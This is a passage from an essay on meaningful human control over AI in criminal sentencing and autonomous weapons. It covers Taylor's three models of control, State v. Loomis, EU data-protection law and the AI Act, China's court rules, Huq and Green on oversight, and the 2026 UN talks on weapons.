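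An officer who sends a well-tested drone to destroy tanks in an emptied valley can meet both conditions for meaningful human control, though nobody approves the individual strikes. An analyst who has no time to check the names he approves, and does not understand the program that produced them, fails the second condition. Unless somebody above him meets it, the strikes are not under meaningful human control, even though a human approved every one.

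This seems right about responsibility for wrongs. It is less helpful for the burglar whose sentence is correct, because the program that sentenced him could meet both conditions without anybody having considered his case. The first condition also leaves open whose reasons the machine should respond to, which matters more in a court than on a battlefield, because a court claims to sentence on everyone's behalf.

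Taylor compares three answers to that question. The first, which he calls meaningful judicial control, requires the judge herself to control each sentence. This would certainly preserve condemnation, but he doubts that courts can achieve it. Judges would need to know why the program recommends what it does, and the company behind COMPAS keeps its workings secret. Even a judge who understood the program might come to defer to it. The second, meaningful human control, allows anybody to exercise that control, including the programmers. Taylor finds this too loose, because a victim needs to see that the community takes her rights seriously, and the disapproval of an engineer at a private company would not show her that.

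He settles on meaningful public control, which requires that people acting for the political community control the sentences. They need not be judges, and could be officials at an agency that designs the program. He sees two obstacles. If the program has learned its own rules, its designers may not be responsible for what it recommends. If a company built it, the designers may not be acting for the public, so the state would have to write strict specifications into the contract or build the program itself. He also considers an easier route, on which citizens would be responsible for any program that followed their widely shared convictions. But that might show only that the public should pay when the program goes wrong, not that the sentences are the public's own decisions.

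Public control is easier to achieve than judicial control, and it would convey as much condemnation as a sentencing commission's guidelines do. But if the burglar is owed a person who answers for the particular sentence he receives, only judicial control provides one. In that case, Taylor's doubts about whether judges can keep control are a reason to give them more time and simpler programs before settling for public control.

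### What the rules require of a judge

Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison in Wisconsin after pleading guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A COMPAS report had rated him a high risk. He appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge a score whose workings were a trade secret. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis*, and the United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Wisconsin court required a written warning about the tool's limits. It also held that a score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but the dice experiment suggests that a judge is poorly placed to know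 this.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A separate directive for the police and criminal courts also forbids such decisions unless a law allows them with safeguards that include human intervention.

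Having a human sign every sentence may not keep Joe's decisions from counting as "solely" automated. European regulators have advised that token human involvement is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By that reasoning, if Joe always follows a program, producing its output is itself an automated decision.

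The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case. According to its preamble, AI may support judges but must not replace them. Developers will have to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard the output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from his profile or personality. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about criminal activity.

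China's Supreme People's Court issued a rule in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but never decide for them, however advanced it becomes, and that the judge bears the responsibility. Stern reports that a platform called Phoenix analyses the case and drafts a judgment, which the judge reviews and signs. By April 2025 courts had reportedly used it in more than 15,000 cases and become nearly 40 per cent more efficient. Some of that gain must come from less typing. If some also comes from judges thinking less about the case, the rule keeps them responsible for decisions that Phoenix partly makes.

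| Rule | What a person must do | Whether Judge Joe could comply |
|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* | Give reasons that support the sentence without the score | Yes, if he can write them afterwards |
| EU data protection law | Take a real part in the decision | No, if anyone proves that he always defers |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversee a system designed so that he can overrule it | Probably, since he can overrule it and doesn't |
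| China's 2022 rule | Review the result and bear responsibility | Yes |

Stern also warns of "technology creep", in which courts readily accept tools that count as support and more extensive uses may follow. Even support tools can settle a great deal. In Brazil, a program called VICTOR helps filter which appeals reach the supreme court, a task that looks administrative but can affect whether an appeal is heard.

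### Whether there should be a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that the law should recognise a general right to have a human decide. He examines what might justify one, including accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, the wish for individual treatment, and harm to people outside the case, and concludes that none of these supports a general right. Machines are sometimes more accurate than people. A person can have a hearing and an explanation in a process that uses a machine, and may get neither from an official. Huq proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Roughly, a tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual rates, so that about 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent chance of reoffending do reoffend.

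Huq's criticism is strongest against rights that a human signature is enough to satisfy. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He thinks the policies may do harm by making faulty tools look safe and by letting agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff, a worry Elish shares. He proposes that, before adopting a tool, agencies show that a human can oversee it.

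But only forecasts can be well calibrated, so Huq's replacement does not cover how much punishment a burglar deserves. More accurate scores also do not help if the burglar's complaint is that no one answers for his sentence. So a right to a human decision still makes sense for condemning and punishing, as long as the person deciding has to have considered the case. A defendant could enforce this right by asking the judge to explain, in terms of his case, why she accepted the program's figure.

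### What the rules require of an army

American policy does not require anyone to approve each strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this when the military need is urgent. The government says this judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The officer who sends a drone to the valley makes a similar decision, and whether it amounts to meaningful control depends on how much she knows about what the weapon will find there.

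The international talks have taken a similar line. The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, had asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled out four ways of exercising human judgement and control in the July draft, none of which requires a person to approve a strike. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon. Its users would limit things such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Only a human could change its targets or mission, and somebody would be able to switch it off.

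The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September. According to its chair, in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the text includes a description of the weapons, the prohibitions that follow from the law of war, a requirement of control and human judgement with details of how people exercise them, and measures on risk and accountability. The states gave up a good deal to reach consensus, and Human Rights Watch lists references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the cuts. An officer would need these properties to know what kind of weapon she was releasing, and without them its actions could surprise her even if she controlled it.

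States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey said before the adoption that the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia told the later meeting that states should choose their own forms of control and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

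The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule confining the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That rule would exclude buses, for example, because a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying ordinary passengers by the time the weapon finds it. These limits are sensible because they would leave machines the targets that need the least judgement, and leave humans to decide about people who may be surrendering or who fight part-time. They would also answer much of the objection from dignity without requiring a definition of dignity, although the weapons could still kill a tank's crew.

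The full conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, and campaigners had asked for a treaty within a year. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

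The states agreed to "elaborate" an accord by 2028, Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The conference's president explained that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend whether the result should be binding, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that possibility was "still open", A News reported.

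Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, and cluster bombs a decade later, wrote their own treaties outside the convention, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Those three countries would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, but it might still make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, as the mine treaty did.

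The two largest military powers have so far offered each other only assurances. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither side has published what a person would have to know or do to count as involved, so an officer who approved a list of names without reading it could meet Bessent's description.
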